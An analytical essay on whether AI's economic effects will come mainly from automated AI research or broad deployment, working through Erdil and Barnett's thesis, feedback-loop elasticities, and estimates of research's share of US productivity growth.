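# Whether AI's transformative effects will come mainly from automated research or from broad economic deployment

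## The two views and the economics needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) could transform the economy by two routes. In the first, a company fills a data centre with AI systems that do the work of AI researchers. They propose ideas, write code, run experiments and train a better generation of AI systems, which then takes over the research. If each generation arrives faster than the last, the data centre may soon do decades of science and engineering while life outside hardly changes. In the second, AI systems take up ordinary work in offices, shops and factories, a few tasks at a time, until they supply a large part of the world's labour and the extra workers make output grow much faster. Both can happen at once, so the disagreement is about which will account for most of the effect.

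The research-centred view holds that AI's largest effects will come from automating research, above all research on AI itself. The deployment-centred view holds that they will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for the deployment-centred view in a 2025 essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

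### From Good's argument to the AI companies

The research-centred view goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument in the 2000s and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process.

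The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a machine that can improve itself will not necessarily do so at an increasing pace. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the research may have to wait for something that intelligence alone cannot supply, such as the computing power to run experiments.

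Economists have since worked out what Good's conclusion would require. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation by AI would make economic growth accelerate or even become explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising and output in the model becomes infinite in finite time. Their analysis covers AI-driven automation in general, so both camps can draw on it. Tom Davidson's 2023 model is built around computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues count it among the first formal models of how an AI "takeoff" would unfold.

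Davidson is now among those who disagree with Erdil and Barnett. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, Davidson and Daniel Eth argue that once AI can do all of AI research, better software alone could probably keep AI progress accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (2025) adds two more feedback loops, through better chip designs and through making more chips, and puts the chance that chip production by itself could sustain acceleration at about 80%. Making more chips requires factories and the industries that supply them, so that loop partly fits the deployment-centred view.

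Another reply is that Erdil and Barnett are right about the arithmetic of growth but overstate its importance. Competing governments may gain more power from automated research in AI, chip design and weapons than from a larger economy, and may direct AI to that research first.

Erdil and Barnett respond mainly to the heads of the leading AI companies. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, and Erdil and Barnett count three of these as research, in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked in an interview about AI curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI is more moderate in "Three Observations". He compares AI to the transistor, a discovery that spread throughout the economy, but still expects AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else".

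Of the three statements, only Altman's, as the essay reports it, compares research with everything else. Amodei and Hassabis were describing what AI might do for people, which is a good reason to emphasize cured diseases whichever route adds more to output. The executives' examples are also mostly from medicine and energy, whereas the formal arguments from Good to Davidson concern AI research, a small part of all research but the part that could speed up its own progress. Altman has elsewhere made that connection, saying that perhaps nothing about AI is as significant as its use to speed up AI research.

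### The "general automation explosion"

The deployment-centred view has its own theory of runaway growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did, and identified three forces that might do so.

The first force is that investment could increase the supply of labour. An economy can invest part of its income in more machines, but it can't enlarge its population that way. If AI systems can do people's work, it can invest in more workers too. Doubling both machines and workers should roughly double output, and since a larger economy also tends to find better methods, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. The second force is how quickly an AI workforce could grow, and the third is the jump in output when a lot of work is automated in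 a short period. None of the three depends on the new workers being researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu also considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend.

Epoch AI later built a loop of this kind into GATE, a model of the whole economy in which investment buys computing power, computing power makes AI more capable, and more capable AI automates more work. In an economic feedback loop like this, AI raises output or revenue, which pays for more chips, data and research, and these improve AI.

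In their 2025 essay, Erdil and Barnett use the theory to argue that research would not be the most valuable use of a technology able to automate all research, either before or after AI outperforms people at everything. They accept that the technology would be highly valuable even if used only for research, adding at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

They give several reasons. They estimate that explicit research, meaning work done and paid for as R&D, explains only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. Much of the benefit of this research goes to people other than the firm that paid for it, so a firm will often earn more by using its AI systems elsewhere. The loop in which AI improves AI software will probably run short of computing power for experiments. And an AI system able to do everything a researcher does, including laboratory work and managing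 long projects, could also do most other jobs.

In place of the data centre full of geniuses they offer a picture with four parts:

1. AI becomes able to do more tasks step by step, mainly because companies build more computing power and only secondarily because of clever research.
2. Businesses use AI for a widening range of work across the economy, and in the end growth accelerates greatly.
3. Before AI brings explosive progress in the economy, medicine or technology, several waves of automation have already upset labour markets and changed what the public thinks of AI.
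4. At every moment, including after AI can speed up science, the main channel for its effects is the automation of work outside R&D.

Erdil and Barnett call this a "general automation explosion". They think growth might reach ten times today's rate or more. They disagree with the research-centred camp about how growth would get there and how visible the approach would be, because they expect years or even decades of disruptive automation first.

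The fourth part is the boldest. The first three are mostly about the order of events, and all three could be true while the fourth is false, if automated research became the main source of change late in the process. The essay's evidence on how growth has worked since 1988 is only indirectly relevant to that late stage, because the researchers would no longer be human.

Both sides have a stake in the question. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis run companies that build advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which, according to *You Better Mechanize*, intends to help automate labour.

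### A worked example

Comparing the two views requires a few ideas from growth economics. A bakery example with made-up numbers can introduce most of them.

Ten bakers with ten ovens bake 1,000 loaves an hour. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, here 100 loaves. A year later the same ten bakers have eleven ovens and bake 1,060 loaves an hour, so labour productivity has risen by 6%.

Part of the rise comes from capital deepening, which means that each baker has more equipment to work with. We can estimate the size of that part with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another while everything else stays the same. The elasticity of output Y with respect to an input X is ∂log Y / ∂log X. If the elasticity of bread with respect to ovens is 0.4, then 10% more ovens should yield about 4% more bread. The other 2% is growth in total factor productivity,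 the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain.

Total factor productivity is a remainder, and the accounts don't show what caused it. If a bakery's productivity rises, the owner may have paid a food chemist to develop a faster dough, which is explicit research. The bakers may also have learned which oven runs hot, or the owner may have copied a better shift plan from the bakery across the road. Much of the disagreement over how far research drives growth is about how to divide this remainder among such causes.

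An elasticity describes the effect of small changes from the current situation. Suppose a bakery has ten bakers and eleven ovens, and its bread output has an elasticity of 0.6 with respect to bakers. One more baker would add about 6% to output, but if the bakery hired ninety more, most of them would add little because the ovens would become a bottleneck. The automation that both camps have in mind is a very large change, so today's elasticities are only a starting point for judging its effects.

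The remaining idea is the feedback loop with diminishing returns, which needs an AI company as its example instead of the bakery. Suppose the company produces algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Better algorithms have raised it a great deal. By one measure they cite, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

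In this example, the company's human staff and chips stay constant, and efficiency starts at 1 and grows by 10% in the first year. Later growth depends on the elasticity of the yearly improvement with respect to the level of efficiency already reached. If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling efficiency raises the yearly improvement from 0.10 to about 0.14, which is growth of only 7% from the new level of 2. The table shows the results for three elasticities.

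| Elasticity of new improvements with respect to efficiency | Yearly growth at efficiency 1 | At efficiency 2 | At efficiency 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 7% | 5% | Progress fizzles out |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | Progress stays steady |
| 1.5 | 10% | 14% | 20% | Progress keeps speeding up |

The dividing line is therefore 1. Above 1, progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. In all three rows, the company's past work helps it make further improvements, so there is a feedback loop. But a feedback loop alone is not enough for an explosion, and Good skipped this step in his argument.

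AI changes the sum by adding a second path. Past improvements affect future ones directly, by making the next idea easier or harder to find. They also make the AI more capable, and a more capable AI does more of the research. To get the strength of a path, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it, and then they add the paths together:

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

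In an example with invented values, the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.5 and the effect of capability on research is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress fizzles out. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, the effect of capability on research rises to 1.6, the total rises to 1.2 and progress accelerates. The total can fall back below 1 once experiments or data run short, and progress would then be fast for a while without becoming an explosion.

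The economic feedback loop is a longer path in the same sum. More capable AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips and data, and these improve the next AI. The two camps can therefore agree on the equation and still disagree about which of its terms are large.

When readers challenged the thesis in the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Barnett used this vocabulary to state it more precisely. Barnett wrote that automating R&D alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labour broadly. Technological progress may still matter enormously, because it also needs infrastructure, tools and supporting workers, which the essay does not count as explicit research.

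Put this way, the thesis does not directly contradict Eth and Davidson, who claim that the total can exceed 1 for AI software. AI software could improve at an accelerating pace while most of the added output came from using it in ordinary jobs. One critic in the same discussion argued from the other side that money spent on automating a single narrow task might instead have gone towards 100,000 artificial researchers, who could then automate 100,000 tasks. On that reasoning, even the bakery robot counts as a product of automated research.

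## Deciding what "mainly" should measure

An economist could credit the bakery robot to the research that designed it or to the bread it bakes. The same choice comes up for almost everything AI might do, so whether its effects come "mainly" from research or from ordinary work depends partly on what one counts. There are at least six candidates:

- company revenue, meaning what customers pay for AI that does research compared with AI that does other work
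- total output, the value of everything the economy produces in a year
- the growth rate of that output
- the speed of AI progress
- national power, meaning what a country can make its rivals do or stop them from doing
- welfare, including benefits such as longer life that output statistics miss

Erdil and Barnett make claims about several of these measures in the same essay. They expect AI systems to earn most of their revenue outside research, and this other work to be worth more to the economy than research. They also think automating this work will do the most to speed up medicine and technology. Any one of these claims could be true while another is false.

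### Valuable, or most valuable

Erdil and Barnett deny only that research would be the most socially or economically valuable use of a technology able to automate it. They grant automated research alone a few percentage points of annual growth, which would be a large gain given that American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988.

A forecast that automated research would transform medicine or double the growth rate therefore does not refute them. A critic has to show that the same AI systems would achieve less in offices, factories and hospitals. Their denial is also broader than their evidence, because "socially" includes health and security, while nearly all their figures are about productivity.

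### Barnett's definition

Barnett's wording of the thesis in the LessWrong discussion amounts to a test based on total output. The thesis is that, compared with an economy without AI, automating only research would raise output significantly less than automating only other labour would.

Suppose output is 100 without AI, 110 with automated research, 130 with automated labour and 170 with both. The thesis holds, since research alone adds 10 and labour alone adds 30. But both together add 70, which is 30 more than the sum of the separate gains. This extra 30 appears only when automated workers use what automated researchers discover, and the test doesn't count it for either side. If both kinds of automation arrive close together, this joint gain could be the largest part of the total.

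Barnett also put the thesis in terms of elasticities, which is a slightly different test because elasticities describe small changes, not full automation. Neither version includes a time frame. Research often takes years to yield benefits, so its effects will look smaller one year after automation than twenty years after.

The test also depends on what counts as research. Barnett counts only explicit research, not the infrastructure, tools and supporting workers that technical progress needs. AI-controlled machines that build a laboratory would therefore count as deployment, and so would a factory making chips for AI researchers.

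That is reasonable accounting, since it follows how firms and governments record their spending. But it makes the thesis easier to defend, because research gets less of the credit when it is defined more narrowly. Someone who counts the laboratory and the chip factory as part of research could agree with Barnett about every event and still reach the opposite conclusion.

### Revenue, output and growth

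Revenue is the easiest of the six to observe, but it is a poor guide to the value of research. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) reports economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators since the Second World War captured only about 2.2% of the total benefit from their innovations. They began with about 7%, but their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and competitors copied the innovations.

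Erdil and Barnett use this kind of spillover to explain why companies will sell AI for other work. That makes sense as a prediction about companies, but it also means that measuring by revenue could make deployment look more important even if research did more good. Revenue can also understate the benefits of deployment, because AI labour is an innovation that competitors can copy. If competition makes AI bookkeeping cheap, the customers keep most of the benefit. When a company uses AI to improve its own AI, that research has no customer, so its benefit appears only in the sales of the company's other products.

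The answer can also depend on whether we measure output or growth. Suppose automating ordinary work raises output by 50% once, while automated research raises it by an extra 2% every year. The gain from ordinary work is much larger at first, but the gain from research overtakes it in year 21. Erdil and Barnett would reject the assumption of a one-time gain, since they expect the larger economy to reinvest and grow faster too. On growth, they therefore disagree with the research-centred camp about facts as well as definitions.

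The way statisticians measure growth affects both views. They average the growth of different products, weighting each by its share of spending. If AI doubles production of something every year but people spend only 2% of their money on it, it adds 2 percentage points to annual growth. Meanwhile, people may spend more on new things that are still slow to produce. Measured growth could then stay modest while the economy's technical abilities increased enormously.

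### Cures and other benefits outside the accounts

One objection to the essay is that a cure for cancer would be worth far more than its effect on output. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) provides a way to estimate that value, starting from what people would pay for an extra year of life. This includes the year's income, the value of free time, and the enjoyment people get from consumption beyond what they pay for it. If this extra enjoyment is worth as much as the spending itself, a year of life is worth over four times annual income, or more than $180,000 for a man earning $45,000.

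Murphy and Topel's *The Value of Health and Longevity* (NBER, 2005) estimates that a permanent 1% cut in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans, and a cure about $50 trillion. National accounts leave out the value of such gains. The paper estimates that counting the value of the twentieth century's gains in longevity would raise American output per person by 10 to 50%, depending on the period.

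When a reader of the essay raised cures and the end of ageing, Barnett answered with the definition based on output. His answer supports the thesis about output but doesn't settle the essay's broader claim about social value. The distinction between explicit research and technical progress is a better reply. A cure also needs factories, clinics and staff, and Murphy and Topel treat better nutrition and access to care as possible sources of health alongside medical knowledge. Their $50 trillion is the value of the cure, however people receive it. It also excludes costs, and they found that for some groups, especially elderly women, the added cost of health care since 1970 exceeded the value of the extra years.

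Still, the objection has merit. If AI research found a cheap pill that existing factories could make, most of its value would come from the discovery, and hardly any would appear in economic output.

A related complaint is that the company leaders were never dividing credit between research and deployment. This is true of Amodei and Hassabis but less so of Altman, who did compare science with everything else. Even if the complaint held for all three, it would mean only that Erdil and Barnett had not refuted them, and the deployment-centred view could still be correct.

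### AI progress and national power

The speed of AI progress is the measure most favourable to the research-centred view. Better AI research raises it directly, while automating shops or offices helps only indirectly, for example by paying for chips. But research may not be the main cause even by this measure. Erdil and Barnett expect additional computing power to contribute more than cleverer research, and building the chips and power stations counts as ordinary work under their definition.

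A different objection concerns national power. A government may care less about total output than about leading its rivals in a few fields, such as AI, chip design, cyber operations and weapons. It may therefore automate research in those fields first, if it can direct AI towards them. Otherwise, companies will sell AI to whoever pays most.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues more generally for separating power from output. Kokotajlo thinks humanity could lose most of its ability to reduce the risks from AI before world output speeds up. Better AI would cause both, but they may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace clerks, but it could be the power behind a political faction. Rival superpowers might also keep their best technology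 secret, so that it would hardly affect output.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. The example is better evidence that power can shift before output growth accelerates than it is for the research-centred view, because the conquerors depended on ships, ports and forts that were already in wide use. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had proposed output growth as a measure of AI's takeoff, was not persuaded by Kokotajlo's argument. He expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so he expects growth to speed up before the point of no return.

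Deployment alone may also create power. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two rival economies, one of which starts with a temporary lead in AI. The lead can grow because AI improves itself. It can also grow because the leader uses AI widely, learns from using it and invests the income in more hardware. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 2,024 of the simulations. Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 (96%) of these. In the other 82, learning from use and reinvestment were enough, though they generally took longer.

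The 96% figure is weak evidence of how likely each route is in reality. Sytsma drew the strength of self-improvement at random from −0.3 to 0.5 and counted every value above zero as an intelligence explosion, so about five draws in eight included one from the start. Any such run went into the 96% even if reinvestment also contributed. The more useful result is that dominance is possible in the model without self-improving AI. But Sytsma measures dominance by income, so the model cannot test the claim that a country might gain decisive power without a much larger economy.

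### The period, and the first cause

Erdil and Barnett apply their claim both before and after AI exceeds people at all relevant tasks, and a critic could accept it for one period but dispute it for the other. Before that point, much depends on which jobs AI can do first, and therefore on whether research needs narrow or broad capabilities. After it, AI can do any job, and the answer depends on where one more AI worker would add the most value.

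The answer also depends on whether one counts years or adds up gains. Suppose deployment is the larger source of progress for nineteen years and research is the larger source only in the twentieth. If each year's gains are double the previous year's, the twentieth year brings more than the first nineteen combined. Research could then account for most of the total change, even though deployment led in nineteen of the twenty years.

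Many people who expect research to matter most think that AI will automate AI research, that this research will produce much better AI, and that the better AI will automate everything else. Research would set off this sequence, but AI doing ordinary work could still contribute the most to output.

First causes are a poor basis for dividing credit because one can usually find an earlier cause. Automated researchers need chips, and a company may have bought those chips with revenue from earlier AI products, which would make deployment the first cause. Human research came before both deployment and automated research. Erdil and Barnett agree that new technology is essential to long-run growth, but they credit explicit research with only a small part of that growth.

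A more informative measure is how long the result would have taken without the supposed cause. If human researchers would have built the same AI one year later, automating their work brought the benefits forward by a year. If they would have needed fifty more years, much more of the benefit is due to automated research, even if all the added output comes from ordinary jobs.

### An invented country

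A hypothetical country of 20 million people produces $1 trillion a year. Its leading AI company sells AI workers to businesses and uses AI for research on medicine, cyber operations and AI itself. After ten years, AI has taken over most of the ordinary jobs it can do, so the gains from that work are slowing, while the gains from research are still speeding up.

The medical research has produced a cure for cancer that existing factories and hospitals can supply. It prevents 50,000 deaths a year and gives each patient 15 more years on average, or 750,000 years of life in total. If each year of life is valued at $200,000, four times the average income, the total is worth $150 billion. For simplicity, the patients are all retired, so the cure adds nothing to output.

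| Measure in year ten | Automating research alone | Automating ordinary work alone | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | $3 billion | $30 billion | Ordinary work |
| Total output | +$40 billion | +$150 billion | Ordinary work |
| Growth rate | +1 percentage point | +0.5 percentage points | Research |
| Time for AI software to double in efficiency | Falls from 12 months to 4 | Falls from 12 months to 10 | Research |
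| National power | Can disable a rival's military networks | Can tax a larger economy | Probably research |
| Welfare | +$190 billion | +$150 billion | Research |

The deployment-centred view is right about this country by Barnett's definition, and an investor would agree. But a defence ministry or a cancer patient would have good reason to favour the research-centred view.

Some of these results would change easily. If the cure prevented half as many deaths, the welfare gain from research would fall to $115 billion, below the gain from ordinary work. If treatment required thousands of new clinics staffed by AI nurses, some of the cure's value would belong to deployment. If automating both kinds of work raised output by $250 billion, $60 billion of that would be a joint gain that appears in neither column.

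## Estimating how much of today's growth comes from research

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett reach their figure of about a fifth by starting with the growth that official statisticians attribute to privately financed research, about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1988 to 2022. They then add about as much again for public research. The total of 0.4 points is half of the growth in total factor productivity (0.8% a year) and 21% of the growth in labour productivity (1.9%).

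### Checking the inputs

Newer data support the totals. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour productivity in American business outside farming grew by 2.0% a year from 1987 to 2024. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, a more skilled workforce 0.3 and total factor productivity 0.9 (these sum to 2.1 because of rounding). Private research accounts for 0.2 points of the contribution from total factor productivity.

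The 0.2 figure depends on an assumed rate of return, because nobody can directly observe how much one firm's research adds to the productivity of others. The Bureau adds up past research spending into a stock, subtracts depreciation, and multiplies each year's increase in the stock by the assumed rate. For private research it uses 30%, which it chose from a large group of studies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012). In 2016 the private stock grew by about $55 billion. At a 30% return, that adds $16 billion of output, and the Bureau reports a contribution of 0.09 points for that year. The contribution is proportional to the assumed return, so a return of 45% would raise the long-run figure from 0.2 to 0.3.

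For public research, Erdil and Barnett rely on *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023). A simple correlation between public research and productivity could mislead, since governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore picked out the major changes in five federal agencies' research budgets since the Second World War that did not seem to respond to economic conditions. They then followed productivity for 15 years after each change.

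When extra civilian funding raised the stock of government research by 1%, total factor productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. Some of this came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that expanded at the same time. Subtracting that part leaves an estimated elasticity of 0.11, which implies that public research added 0.19 percentage points a year to growth between 1990 and 2021. Erdil and Barnett used an earlier version of the paper, in which public research explained a quarter of growth in total factor productivity. The December 2025 version puts the share at a fifth since the war, but the change hardly matters here, because 0.19 is almost exactly the figure required for their calculation.

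The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* gives a much lower figure for public research, 0.05 points a year for 1987 to 2016. It assumes a return of 10% because much public research has no commercial aim, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140 to 210% on civilian research. Their figure is better evidence because they estimate it from data, but it isn't very secure. The result is only marginally significant without the years around the start of the space race, and the elasticity ranges from 0.09 to 0.18 depending on how fast research is assumed to become obsolete.

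The Bureau's 0.2 covers only spillovers, the benefits that reach firms other than the one that paid for the research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* says the total effect must also include the direct returns to the firms doing the research. The accounts put those returns under capital deepening, because statisticians treat research as an asset that its owner uses, like a machine. An index of their contribution in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, part of the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 101.5 in 2024, or about 0.13 points a year. Adding this to Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 gives 0.53 points, or 28% of labour productivity growth.

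### The cross-check from spending

Erdil and Barnett estimate that capital deepening supplies about half of labour productivity growth and private research about a tenth. They check this against spending by American firms, since one might expect firms to spend five times as much on capital as on research. By their figures, firms spend about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on research.

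The match depends on two stated assumptions, that returns diminish equally fast for both kinds of spending and that other sources of productivity, such as better management, are hard to buy. It also requires firms to invest for the sake of the benefits being compared. The check fails on this last requirement because the tenth attributed to private research consists of spillovers, which go to other firms.

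Using the direct returns of 0.13 points instead gives a ratio of about six, since other capital contributed about 0.8 points. That is still close to five, but the agreement is almost automatic because the Bureau works out each asset's contribution partly from what the asset costs its owner. The $5 trillion also includes spending to replace worn-out machines and to equip additional workers, neither of which gives the average worker more capital. The cross-check therefore reasonably explains why firms spend as they do, but it is weak evidence about what research does for the economy as a whole.

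### Who gets the credit for new machines

The main objection from growth theory is that better technology causes much of the capital deepening. In the bakery, suppose a food chemist's faster dough lets the same bakers and ovens produce 6% more bread. Each oven now earns more, so the owner buys additional ovens until their number has grown in the same proportion as the bread. With an elasticity of 0.4 for ovens, the final increase *g* must satisfy

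*g* = 6% + 0.4*g*

which gives *g* = 10%. An economist doing the accounts would record 6 points of productivity growth and 4 points of capital deepening, although the owner would not have bought the ovens without the new dough.

For the whole economy, the rule is to divide the productivity gain by labour's share of income, about 0.6. Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points become 0.67 points, or about 35% of labour productivity growth. This is our own rough arithmetic, not a published estimate. Including the direct returns to firms would raise the share to somewhat over 40%.

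The Bureau concedes in its technical note that growth accounting deals only with immediate causes, so when technical progress makes better capital possible, it attributes the whole gain to the capital.

The objection is sound, but it helps the research-centred view less than it may seem to. Better management also makes new machines worth buying, so the correction raises the contribution of every part of total factor productivity, and research still explains only half of the total. The rule also assumes that capital and output grow at the same rate, but in the Bureau's data, output per unit of capital has fallen by 0.4% a year since 1987, so some of the capital deepening had other causes.

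Research spillovers add about 20% of growth if the stock of machines stays on its actual path, but about 35% of growth would eventually disappear without them. The second figure is more relevant to automated research, provided that investment follows the discoveries.

### Counting the remainder as ideas

Charles Jones, a co-author of the 2017 analysis of AI and explosive growth, estimates a larger share. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) breaks down the growth in American income per person, which has averaged about 2% a year since the 1950s. It attributes 0.5 percentage points to more education and 0.2 to a larger proportion of people in work. It tentatively attributes another 0.3 to better allocation of resources, based mainly on evidence that declining discrimination let more women and Black Americans use their talents. It attributes the remaining 1.0 points, about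 half the total, to new ideas.

Jones then splits this last part, assuming an elasticity of one third. The labour force grew by about 1% a year, so population growth explains about 0.3 points by supplying more researchers. A rise in the share of workers doing research explains the other 0.7 points.

Part of the gap between Jones's estimate and Erdil and Barnett's comes from a difference in units. Jones measures productivity in a way that already includes the capital it induces, and 1.0 points on that scale are about 0.6 on the Bureau's. The rest of the gap arises because Jones attributes to ideas whatever growth the other causes don't explain. That is a large assumption, and the unexplained remainder has changed before. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), a similar earlier exercise that did not account for better allocation, put the growth of ideas at 1.61% a year.

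| What the estimate includes | Points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public spillovers, both at the Bureau's assumed returns | 0.25 | 13% |
| Spillovers, with the higher figure for public research (Erdil and Barnett) | 0.4 | 21% |
| The same, plus direct returns to firms | 0.53 | 28% |
| Erdil and Barnett's 0.4, plus the capital it induces | 0.67 | 35% |
| Everything not explained by other causes (Jones) | 1.0 | 50% |

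Jones's figure is a share of growth in income per person, while the others are shares of labour productivity growth of 1.9%. The rows for Jones and for Erdil and Barnett are published estimates, and the other three combine published figures.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide growth differently, modelling production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. They find that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people, so a task's productivity grows faster once machines take it over. Princeton's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises their result as automation accounting for around half of past growth. The numbers are preliminary, but the mechanism makes any division of credit between research and deployment look somewhat artificial, because research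 helped machines improve quickly and the economy gained from this only to the extent that firms used the machines.

### The return on a dollar of research

A small share of growth is compatible with a high return, because the United States spends only about 2.7% of its output on research. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (this Jones is Benjamin), imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research budget, but it reaches every later level of income a year late. The benefit per dollar is therefore

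(*g* / *r*) / *s*

where *g* is the growth that a year of research produces, *r* the rate at which we discount the future, and *s* the proportion of output spent on research. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research at 2.7% of output, a dollar of research returns $13.30.

Jones and Summers then consider why this estimate might be wrong. If the benefits take ten years to arrive, the return falls to $8.10. If new ideas are useful only once firms build them into new equipment, and we count all capital deepening as a cost, it falls to $4. Counting better health, or product improvements that price statistics miss, can raise it to $10 or even $20. Their conservative estimate is about $5.

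We can't use these numbers to estimate how much growth comes from research, because the basic calculation assumes that all of it does. But we can use the same formula to calculate the return on research if the share is smaller. If a year's research adds only 0.4 percentage points of growth, Erdil and Barnett's figure, a dollar spent on research still returns about $3 before accounting for delay. Including the induced capital raises the return to about $5, but this leaves out the cost of that capital. So Erdil and Barnett could be right about research's share of growth, and society could still be spending far too little on research.

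That is the return on an average dollar of research spending, and automated research would involve many additional dollars. Jones and Summers think the return on additional research is also high, partly because investors are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. If they can't identify the best projects, the next project they fund should be about as good as the last. This argument is persuasive for a moderate increase in funding, but for a tenfold increase, it matters more whether enough discoveries are within reach.

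### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence on that point is a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth rates of various technologies with the research effort behind them. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, more researchers should have brought faster growth. Jones writes that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

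To compare technologies, the study uses an equation in which the growth rate of a technology *A* depends on research effort *R*:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is set to 1, β is about 0.2 for chips, about 3 for the American economy as a whole and as high as 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. After productivity doubles, the next 1% improvement takes eight times as much research if β is 3, but only 15% more if β is 0.2. This difference matters a great deal for AI research, where the relevant technologies are software and chips.

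The estimate for the whole economy has the same weakness as Jones's growth accounting, because it attributes all growth in total factor productivity to research. Erdil and Barnett call this assumption unsupported. If research explains only half of that growth, the same increase in research effort has produced half as much progress, and β should be about 6 instead of 3. If research contributed a smaller share of past growth, then a surge of research would also achieve less.

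### What the official figures miss

Several omissions make research look less important than it is. Both halves of Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 count only research financed in the United States, but American firms also use discoveries from Germany, Japan and elsewhere. Fieldhouse and Mertens assume in their growth calculation that military research adds nothing, because their estimates of its effect are too imprecise to use. But according to the Bureau's technical note, the military supported the early computer and the Defense Department helped create the internet.

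Statisticians also struggle to account for new and better products. Jones and Summers cite a 1996 commission which found that American price statistics overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year, more than half of it because of new goods and changes in quality. Later reforms corrected some of the error. If the statistics still miss 0.6 points of growth a year, and research caused all of that missing growth, research's share of total growth would be 1.0 out of 2.5 points, or 40%, before counting any induced capital. This is an extreme case, since not every better product comes from research.

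Erdil and Barnett's category of explicit research also omits innovation that isn't recorded as research. In a 2016 survey covering 28 countries, firms reported that formal R&D made up only 55% of their innovation spending, with most of the rest going to equipment and software. The category also leaves out starting a new company, which, as Jones points out, is arguably a kind of research.

Workers also learn on the job. A Swedish ironworks at Horndal became more productive over the years with apparently no new investment, and economists call this the Horndal effect. In aircraft manufacturing, another standard example, workers began learning only after engineers had designed a new plane, so those gains are partly due to research.

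The evidence on management and the spread of known methods favours Erdil and Barnett more clearly. Total factor productivity differs enormously between countries with access to much the same science. In Italy and Spain it fell for two decades, even though neither country lost the knowledge it had. Jones attributes the decline to resources increasingly going to the wrong firms and uses. But a country already using the best methods can't grow for long by copying, so this evidence is less informative about the United States than about countries still catching up.

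These omissions probably make 20% too low an estimate of research's total contribution. An estimate of 30% to 50% seems more reasonable when direct returns and induced capital are included, though explicit research could still account for less than half of growth.

### From a historical share to a sudden increase

These percentages can't be used to predict what would happen if AI multiplied research effort, because a contribution to growth is an elasticity multiplied by the growth of an input, and is small whenever the input grows slowly. Fieldhouse and Mertens credit public research with 0.48 percentage points of growth a year between 1947 and 1969 and only 0.19 since 1990. They use the same elasticity throughout, and the contribution fell mostly because the government's stock of research was growing more slowly.

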